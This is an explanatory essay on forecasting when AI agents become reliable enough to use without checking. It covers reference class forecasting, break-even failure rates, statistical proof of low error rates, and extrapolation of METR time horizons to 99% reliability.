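# Choosing reference classes when forecasting how fast AI reaches deployable reliability

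## What a reference class is and why reliability forecasts depend on one

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as fixing a fault in a piece of software or reconciling a month of invoices. Agents can often complete most tasks of a given kind well before anyone will let them work unchecked. If an agent handles nine invoices in ten correctly, a clerk still has to read all ten, because nobody knows beforehand which one is wrong. A firm that uses such an agent therefore wants to know when it will reach deployable reliability, meaning a failure rate low enough, for a stated task and stated consequences of failure, that people use the system without checking each result.

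AI agents are too new to have a long record of reaching deployable reliability, so many forecasters use the record of something else, such as how long driverless cars took or how fast batteries became cheaper. These past cases form a reference class, a set of cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to forecast from their outcomes. The base rate is how often, or how soon, the outcome occurred within that class. Two forecasters who agree on everything about today's agents can still give dates many years apart if they use different reference classes.

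### Inside and outside views

Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the standard illustration in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision-making. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, was then asked how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The expert also thought the present team was, if anything, slightly below average compared with the others.

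The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg reports that schools rarely used the result, but *The outside view*, a textbook chapter that follows Kahneman's later telling, says nobody used it.

The expert had written down a forecast close to everyone else's just before recalling the other teams. That first forecast took the inside view, which works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the chapters still to write. The second took the outside view, which sets those details aside and starts from the record of similar cases. Inside-view forecasts tend to be too short because a plan lists the steps its makers can foresee, while delays mostly come from events that no one has listed. Each event may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

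Summarizing the expert's figures as "about eight years" describes only the teams that finished. Across all the teams, the chance of finishing by year ten was 60%. If the finishers were spread evenly between years seven and ten, the chance of being done did not pass one half until nine and a half years. A forecaster who studies only technologies that eventually became reliable leaves out the failures, just as the eight-year figure leaves out the other 40% of teams.

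### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky set out the idea in 1979. They argued that people give too little weight to what they called distributional information, the spread of outcomes among comparable cases. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman turned it into advice for company managers in 2003, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large public works, supplied the data that made it a routine tool of government. In Flyvbjerg's version it has three steps:

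1. Choose a class of similar past cases, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, including the extremes.
3. Place the new case in that distribution.

The third step lets some of the inside view back in. Forecasters may have good reason to think their case is better than average, and Lovallo and Kahneman allow for this in proportion to how well the forecaster's hunches have matched outcomes before. If *r* is the correlation between past hunches and outcomes, the usual formula is

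forecast = class average + *r* × (hunch − class average).

Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a studio executive who expects a film to take $95 million, when films in its class average $40 million and *r* is 0.6. The formula moves the forecast 60% of the way from the average to the executive's estimate, giving $73 million. Their calculation, as *The outside view* quotes it, instead moves 60% of the way from the estimate to the average, giving $62 million. This is backwards, because an executive with perfect foresight would have to accept the average. The corrected formula can also be used for AI. Someone with a detailed argument that agents will improve faster than past technologies did can count that argument, but only as far as similar arguments have predicted well before, and few people have a long enough track record to show how well theirs do.

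Most of the evidence that the method works comes from infrastructure. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, and forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Under the rules that followed, the promoter of a rail scheme who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 57% to the estimated base cost. The first recorded use was on a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for risk. The consultants who reviewed it added 57% to the base cost of £255 million and got £400 million.

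Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared large British projects from before and after the change and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects beat the target for finishing within budget, while projects in the United States, where planners had mostly not adopted the method, fell short of it. The effect is large, but some of it is close to automatic. Adding 38% to the budget of a project that was going to overrun by 38% eliminates the overrun without making the project any cheaper. The forecast is still better, which is all the method is meant to provide. Park also raises the more awkward possibility that managers spend a generous budget because they have it, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. The 38% figure comes second-hand from an earlier Treasury review, because the government no longer held the records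 of the individual projects.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies and finds generally favourable but mixed results. One of these studies found that the method beat rival methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another found no urgent reason for Iceland's road authority to adopt it, since the authority's forecasts were already good. Some critics in the same literature doubt that optimism is the main cause of overruns, and put more weight on complexity and honest error.

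Close precedents are harder to find for AI than for infrastructure. A railway planner can look up hundreds of railways. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for the UK Department for Transport, treats 20 to 30 similar past projects as enough for a sound class, while forecasts about AI agents often rely on one or two precedents. Flyvbjerg also warned that the right class is harder to choose when forecasting a new and unfamiliar technology. The infrastructure results are therefore good evidence for using base rates where close precedents exist, but much weaker evidence for any particular class proposed for AI.

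### The reference class problem

The first step is difficult because every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which class to use. John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach took it up again in 1949, long before the method was developed. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) gives the example of a man who wants to know whether he will be alive in fifteen years. He belongs to the class of 40-year-old American males and also to the class of heavy smokers, and the two classes have different survival rates.

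The British transport data contain a case with real numbers. Suppose a planner has to say how likely a new British tunnel is to go over budget. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* has figures for bridges and tunnels worldwide and for the British ones among them:

| Class | Projects | Share over budget | Median overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within |
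|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels worldwide | 117 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 62% |
| Bridges and tunnels in the UK | 6 | 10 in 10 | 51% | 107% |

The tunnel belongs to both classes, so its chance of an overrun is 70% or 100%, depending on which class the planner uses. If the tunnel is estimated to cost £100 million, a planner who wants to be 80% sure of covering the final cost should set aside £162 million or £207 million.

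Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That favours the British class if six projects are enough to be reliable, but they may not be. If the true chance of an overrun were 70% everywhere, all six projects would still go over budget about 12% of the time, so the British record could be bad luck. But the worldwide figure could also hide a real British problem, because 111 of the projects it covers are foreign. To choose between the two classes, the planner needs some reason to think that building in Britain is or isn't different, and the table doesn't contain one.

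In a 2007 paper that Buchholz discusses, the philosopher Alan Hájek further objected that classes can't always be ranked from broad to narrow. British tunnels and tunnels under rivers are both narrower classes than tunnels in general, but neither contains the other, so the rule "take the narrowest" doesn't settle which to use. Hájek also argued that the reference class problem affects every common interpretation of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal degree of belief.

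If a forecaster always prefers a narrower class, the class eventually contains only the case itself. An American court came close to this when sentencing Charles Shonubi, who was caught at a New York airport in 1991 carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. The sentence depended on the total from all eight of his smuggling trips, so the court multiplied the amount from that one trip by eight. That judgment did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence", and the statistics that followed came from other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Buchholz repeats the question of why the class was not all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi's day job was collecting bridge tolls, so toll collectors were formally a candidate class as well.

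Wesley Salmon proposed a more selective rule, to divide a class only by features that change the probability of the outcome. Within a class A, a feature C matters to an outcome B when P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). This resolves the toll collector example. But the rule requires enough data to show which features matter, and AI forecasters have little. A technology plausibly takes longer to earn trust if its failures can kill people, or if a regulator has to approve it. But few technologies have gone from promising demonstration to unsupervised use, and dividing them by even two such features would leave a handful of cases in each group.

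More data will not fully solve the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasting the year in which agents can do bookkeeping unsupervised is an individual case, unlike an insurer's predictions about a million customers.

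Forecasters fill the gap with a view about causes. Lovallo and Kahneman describe a manager planning a plant to make olefins, a group of industrial chemicals, by a new process. The natural reference class is other olefin plants, but Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that chemical plants of any sort with a new process may be a better guide, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does. A manager who follows that advice already has a theory of why plants run late. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* makes the general point: "Reference classes depend on models of the world." So the outside view is less independent of the inside view than the textbook account suggests.

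### Reference class tennis

When the choice of reference class is this free, people can pick one that favours their own conclusion. Suppose one person thinks agents will need twenty years to become dependable and cites a technology that took twenty years. An opponent cites one that took five. The first person objects that the faster technology was never dangerous and offers a third example. People who argue about AI online call this "reference class tennis". Each side keeps answering with another class, and neither learns much about the thing they disagree on. In the worst form, someone treats their chosen class as settling the question, as if "it always goes like this" made any further detail irrelevant.

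Some critics conclude that people should drop the comparisons and reason about the mechanism directly, but that is also how the textbook team made its forecast. Defenders of base rates add that forecasters in ordinary prediction contests are just as free to choose a class, and that looking for one still tends to help them because unaided judgement is easy to improve on. This reply seems fair where good data exist, but it is less convincing when there are only a few loose precedents. Remedies for biased selection then matter a good deal, starting with simply looking up more than one class.

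Another proposed safeguard is to call a set of past cases a reference class only if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other, and otherwise to call the comparison an analogy. This check is useful when the past cases are similar, as with railways, but a new case passes it far too easily when they are mixed enough. The histories people most often cite for AI agents are so mixed that they measure different things, including a waiting time, a level of use, and a price.

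People who argue that AI will take a long time to become reliable enough to deploy usually cite driverless cars. The cars performed well in demonstrations years before companies offered rides with nobody at the wheel, and people take this as evidence that the last gains in reliability take the longest.

Speech recognition and the voice assistants built on it are an example of partial success. Many people dictate messages or set timers by voice, although the systems still make mistakes. The usual lesson is that a technology can spread widely while people still trust it only with small tasks.

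The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of the total produced. People who cite this trend expect the failure rates of AI agents to fall just as regularly.

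## Setting the target: how reliable is reliable enough

The histories of driverless cars, speech recognition and batteries have no common end point, so anyone who forecasts that agents will be "reliable by 2030" has to say which event they mean. Otherwise, two forecasters can give dates ten years apart while expecting the same things to happen.

### Five end events

People use at least five different events to mark the arrival of reliable AI. For an agent that processes invoices, they are:

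1. A demonstration. The agent handles a batch of invoices correctly in front of an audience, perhaps on the third try.
2. Use with a person checking. The agent does the work, and a clerk reads every result before the firm pays.
3. Unsupervised use within limits. The firm pays without a check, but only for certain invoices, say those under $500 from suppliers it already knows.
4. Broad unsupervised use. The agent deals with whatever arrives, over about the same range as the clerk did.
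5. Profitable use at scale. Many firms use the agent, and what they pay covers the computing, the support staff and the cost of the failures.

An AI system is reliable enough to deploy on a narrow task if it can be used unsupervised within limits, but a wide task requires broad unsupervised use. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, cites an industry standard that makes a similar distinction for cars. A car with "high automation" needs no human help in certain conditions, while one with "full automation" can drive wherever and whenever a person could. A robotaxi that serves part of one city in good weather has high automation. People who argue about whether driverless cars have "arrived" often have different levels in mind.

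The five events don't have to happen in the order listed. A person reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits this review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. A forecast about revenue from agents could therefore come true years before a forecast about unsupervised use.

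### Nines and compounding

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The count is useful because success rates make progress look small when reliability is already high. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes 90% of failures.

Long tasks need more nines per step than people tend to expect. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, then it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent needs about 99.99% per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen success rate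 *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps:

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 69 in every row, which matters when forecasting from an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that researchers predict the agent will complete with a stated probability, often 50%. If steps take equal time, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to eight hours takes about six doublings. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found the 50% horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024. At that pace, changing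 the target from 50% to 99% delays the forecast date by about three and a half years.

These results depend on the formula's two assumptions, and real agents break both. Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a very easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% success within 15 turns. The decline came partly from the length of the conversation and partly from the mistakes already in it. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided this second effect, so the formula may be too optimistic for some agents and about right for others.

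### Recovery and shared failures

The other assumption, that any mistake is fatal, makes the formula underestimate success when agents can fix their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unfixed mistake, and the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to fix 99% of its mistakes.

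It is less clear how often agents repair their errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates on long engineering assignments by saving copies of an agent's work as it went along, so that the agent could return to an earlier state and try again with what it had learned. Agents left to find their own errors have a more mixed record. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. A likely reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. If so, forecasters should not assume that more accurate agents will repair a larger share of their errors.

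Voting is another way to catch errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step several times and accepted an answer once it led every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the accepted answer is wrong with a probability of at most

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

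With *p* at 99% and a lead of two votes, the error rate per step is about 0.01%. Reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, which is what a 100-step task needs for 99% success, and the agent generates only slightly more than two answers per step on average. Using a lead of three, a small model solved a disk-moving puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the correct strategy and, unlike most office tasks, it divides into tiny steps whose answers a program can compare exactly.

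Voting also fails when the voters make the same mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates a panel of agents that each err 20% of the time. With independent errors, the majority is wrong in about 2% of cases. If a shared factor raises each agent's error rate to 80% in a tenth of cases, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases, and even unanimous verdicts are wrong 10% of the time.

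Real models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a finding that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. A forecaster who expects second opinions to add the missing nines of reliability should therefore expect fewer nines than the voting formula gives.

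Correlation can help, though, when it concentrates one agent's failures in a few tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are familiar and the agent makes no errors on them, but on the tenth it gets 10% of steps wrong. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if errors were equally likely at every step. Retrying the unfamiliar tasks won't help, since the agent will almost certainly fail them again.

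### The break-even failure rate

The number of nines a firm needs depends on what failures cost it. Let *c* be the cost of checking one result, *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and *f* the share of tasks on which the agent fails. Checking everything costs *c* per task. Checking nothing costs *f* × *L* per task on average. Unsupervised use is therefore cheaper when

*f* < *c*/*L*.

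Suppose a firm pays $5 to check each invoice an AI agent processes. If an uncaught failure costs $50, the firm can stop checking once the failure rate falls below 10%, which takes one nine of reliability (90%). If an uncaught failure costs $5,000, the rate has to fall below 0.1%, which takes three nines (99.9%). An agent that gets nine invoices in ten right breaks even in the first case but fails a hundred times too often in the second. If each additional nine took two years, the second firm would have to keep checking for four years longer than the first.

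Manufacturers have long used this rule to decide whether to inspect parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells quality expert W. Edwards Deming's example of a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit, when a bad one cost $30 to fix later. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing all 60 circuits in each set wasted almost $18 per set. Weather forecasters use the same ratio. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* advises someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss to take them whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%.

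*L* is usually the hardest number to find. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, points out that most of the cost of a bad part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. A tenfold error in *L* moves the target by one nine.

The rule also assumes that checking catches every failure, but in practice checks miss some. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a quick check that finds the obvious errors and a deeper one that costs more. If checks catch only a share *s* of failures, break-even rises to *c*/(*sL*). With checkers who miss half, each check is worth less, so the two thresholds rise to 20% and 0.2% even though the agent is no safer. At a 0.2% failure rate, the firm loses an average of $10 per task whether or not it checks, so it shouldn't use the agent if the agent saves it less than that.

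Cheaper checking has the opposite effect. If better tools cut the cost of a check from $5 to $0.50, the thresholds fall to 1% and 0.01%, so the agent's error rate must be ten times lower before unsupervised use saves money. AI progress that makes checking cheaper can therefore delay unsupervised use, even as other AI progress hastens it.

Under the simple form of the rule, a firm reviews either every action or none. Partial review can make sense if unchecked errors cause more errors in later work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this effect and works out some illustrative cases. With this term, the firm should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, even though it would review none under the simple rule. When the harm is 80% of the cost, it should review 92% of actions.

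### Proving a low failure rate

A firm can't act on a failure rate it doesn't know. Suppose it tests an agent on *n* tasks and sees no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of *f* would produce this result with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A firm therefore has to see about 30 tasks in a row without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

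Good agents will often fail this test. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.05%, half the rate the firm allows, it still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm then needs about 4,700 tasks to show that the agent meets the target. Unless the agent is far better than the target, the firm won't be able to show that it is reliable enough until well after it is. Having the clerk check the agent's work during use is a natural way to collect the evidence, because the clerk's corrections are a record of failures.

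Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The time required depends heavily on the type of failure. With no reported injuries or crashes, the same fleet could show parity on injuries in two months and on crashes in one. Showing that driverless cars have a 20% lower death rate than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or around 500 years.

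Those waiting times also depend on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. Testing an office agent is even faster, since a firm can run 3,000 old invoices through it in an afternoon.

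The harder condition to meet is that the system and its use stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts the RAND conclusion where miles without accidents are the only evidence. But Strigini notes that the inference depends on the car and the pattern of driving staying the same. AI companies replace their models every few months. Strictly, each replacement resets the count, unless the firm has some other reason to think the new model is at least as good. The work may change too, since next year's invoices may be harder than the old ones.

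### What an average failure rate leaves out

Two agents with the same failure rate can differ a great deal in how far a firm can trust them. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge dangerous equipment, and drew out four dimensions of reliability for AI agents:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An inconsistent airline agent might approve a refund on three attempts out of five and refuse it on the other two.
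- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a rephrased request or a database that lists its columns in a new order.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is whether it keeps within its rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Putting a file in the wrong folder is a smaller failure than deleting it.

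Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Aviation regulators also set a separate target for catastrophes, at one per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues accept that distinguishing between dimensions of reliability would be unnecessary for an agent that never fails, since it would score well on all of them. But current agents are well short of that, and in the researchers' tests reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

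Which success rate a forecaster should use depends on whether a deployment needs the agent to succeed at least once or every time. Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 61% of the time would succeed at least once in eight tries 99.9% of the time, and on all eight only 2% of the time. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks. Its pass^8 was about 25%, far below 61% but also far above 2%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Pass@k is the right measure when a cheap test can pick out the successful attempt, as software tests can. Pass^k is the better measure for customer service, because each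 refund request gets one attempt and the firm needs the agent to succeed for every customer.

The predictability of failures can change when an agent is deployed, even if its average failure rate stays the same. The firm in the earlier example pays $5 for a check and loses $5,000 on an uncaught failure, so it needs a failure rate below 0.1% to go without checks. Suppose its agent fails on 10% of tasks, but only 0.05% of the time on the 80% of tasks where it reports high confidence. Nearly all its failures are then in the other 20%, which the firm can send to a clerk while leaving the rest unchecked. This costs an average of $3 per task ($1 for checks and $2 for uncaught failures), compared with $5 for checking everything.

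A second agent that fails on only 1% of tasks, but without warning, would cost $50 per task if nobody checked its work, so the clerk has to keep reading everything it does. The firm can therefore deploy the first agent on most of its work even though that agent still fails ten times as often as the second.

For this to work, the agent's confidence has to distinguish good results from bad ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't use its confidence to choose which results to check. The firm also has to demonstrate the low failure rate on the tasks where it intends to rely on the agent, which in this example means about 3,000 high-confidence tasks without a failure.

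## The starting point: what is measured about the reliability of AI agents

Most forecasts of agent reliability start from METR's time horizons, which METR reports at 50% and 80% success. Many unsupervised uses need 99% or 99.9%, so a forecaster has to extrapolate well beyond those levels, and the forecast date depends heavily on how they do it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests agents on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. To find these times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages how long their successful attempts take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates instead. Each agent attempts each task several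 times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's estimated chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

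A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

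The human times also come from people who are new to the work, such as a freelancer seeing the code for the first time. An employee who knows the system would often finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.57. Putting 99% into the formula then gives

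12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.57) ≈ 14 seconds.

The same agent had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a day and a half of work, but it was 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 15 seconds. That 99% horizon is far shorter than the simple compounding model from the previous section predicts. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of that model for METR's data in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (measured by how long a person would take), so its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes.

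Ord's curve fits Opus 4.6 badly at 80%, where it gives a horizon of nearly four hours instead of one. A Weibull curve, which engineers use when the risk of failure changes over time, can match both measured points. The three curves compare as follows:

| Success rate | METR's curve, slope 0.57 | Constant risk (Ord) | Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
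| 80% | 1 hour | 3.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 1.8 hours | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 14 seconds | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.03 seconds |

The Weibull curve matches the 80% figure only if the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. That can happen even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If some tasks are beyond an agent and others are easy for it, as GPT-5's results suggest, the failures come disproportionately from the hard tasks at every length, and the average curve flattens.

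METR's curve and the Weibull curve give nearly the same horizon at 90% reliability but differ almost threefold at 99%. At 99.9%, both give horizons shorter than any task in METR's suite, which suggests extrapolation beyond the data. The 14-second horizon is best read as "very short", and a forecast that depends on its exact value is fragile.

With that caution, the formula can be used to estimate a date. Suppose a firm wants an agent to succeed on 99% of tasks that take a person 12 hours. If the slope stays the same, the 99% horizon has to double about 11.6 times to get from 14 seconds to 12 hours. This would take 3.5 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 6.8 years at the pace METR first reported, one every seven months. Counting from Opus 4.6, agents would reach the firm's target in mid-2029 or late 2032.

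The slope also determines how many doublings of the horizon it takes to add a nine of reliability. With a slope of 0.57, each doubling cuts the odds of failure on tasks of a fixed length by about a third. A tenfold cut, which adds about one nine, takes 5.8 doublings, or 21 months at the faster pace. With a slope of 1, it would take only 3.3 doublings. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then already have a 99% horizon of seven minutes.

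### How uncertain the measurements are

Errors in the 50% horizon itself are large, but they matter less than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent had nearly exhausted METR's suite, which has few very long tasks. The two ends are about three and a half doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

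The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for the spread between people. A systematic error as large as that spread would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

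The curve's slope is a bigger problem for anyone interested in high reliability. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR points out that agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. The standard curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the whole fitted curve shallower. As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours.

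Those two new figures imply a slope of about 0.9 and a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, 16 times the original estimate. The wait for the 99% horizon to reach 12 hours would fall from 3.5 years to 2.3 at the faster pace, or from 6.8 to 4.4 at the slower one. So a handful of failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes can shift the forecast date by more than the whole confidence interval on the 50% horizon does.

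But for a firm that wants to stop checking invoices, an agent's occasional failures on easy ones are what matter, so they should not be dismissed as noise.

### Whether higher reliability follows the same trend

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also be sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If the marking program for one task in a hundred rejects every answer, no agent can score above 99%.

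Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, by the rule in the previous section. Repeating the same few tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. METR might therefore need more tasks than it has in its whole suite to measure 99% reliability at a single task length.

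METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. The 11.6 doublings depend on this premise, and METR's later work gives it some support. The March note compared many ways of fitting the data by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best method gave all agents the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI systems and found that a common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If all agents do share a slope, the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is constant, so the two horizons double together.

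This support is limited. With so few tasks, separate slopes are hard to estimate, so a common slope can perform better even if the true slopes differ. A slow drift in the slope could also go unnoticed and still shift a forecast by years. Nguyen and Fithian tested the horizons themselves only at 50% and 80% reliability, so their results provide no direct evidence about 99%.

There may also be a limit to how reliable an agent gets on any task, however short. METR tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, prompted by research suggesting that people fail one trivial task in every 100 to 200. This curve predicted the held-out results about as well as the standard one. With a ceiling of 99.5%, an agent fails at least 0.5% of even the shortest tasks, which is half of the failures that a 99% target allows. With a ceiling just under 99%, the agent would have no 99% horizon, and no number of doublings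 would give it one. Reaching 99% would then depend on raising the ceiling, which METR's trend doesn't measure.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Their main finding was that difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

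A 99% horizon that starts at 14 seconds has to cross this flat stretch. Almost four of its 11.6 doublings lie between 2 and 30 minutes, and these might come quickly, with slower progress before and after. A forecaster who saw the 99% horizon jump from 2 minutes to 30 in a few months could easily mistake this for a lasting acceleration. There is also no reason to assume that the relation stays regular beyond 30 hours, where the tasks in this dataset end.

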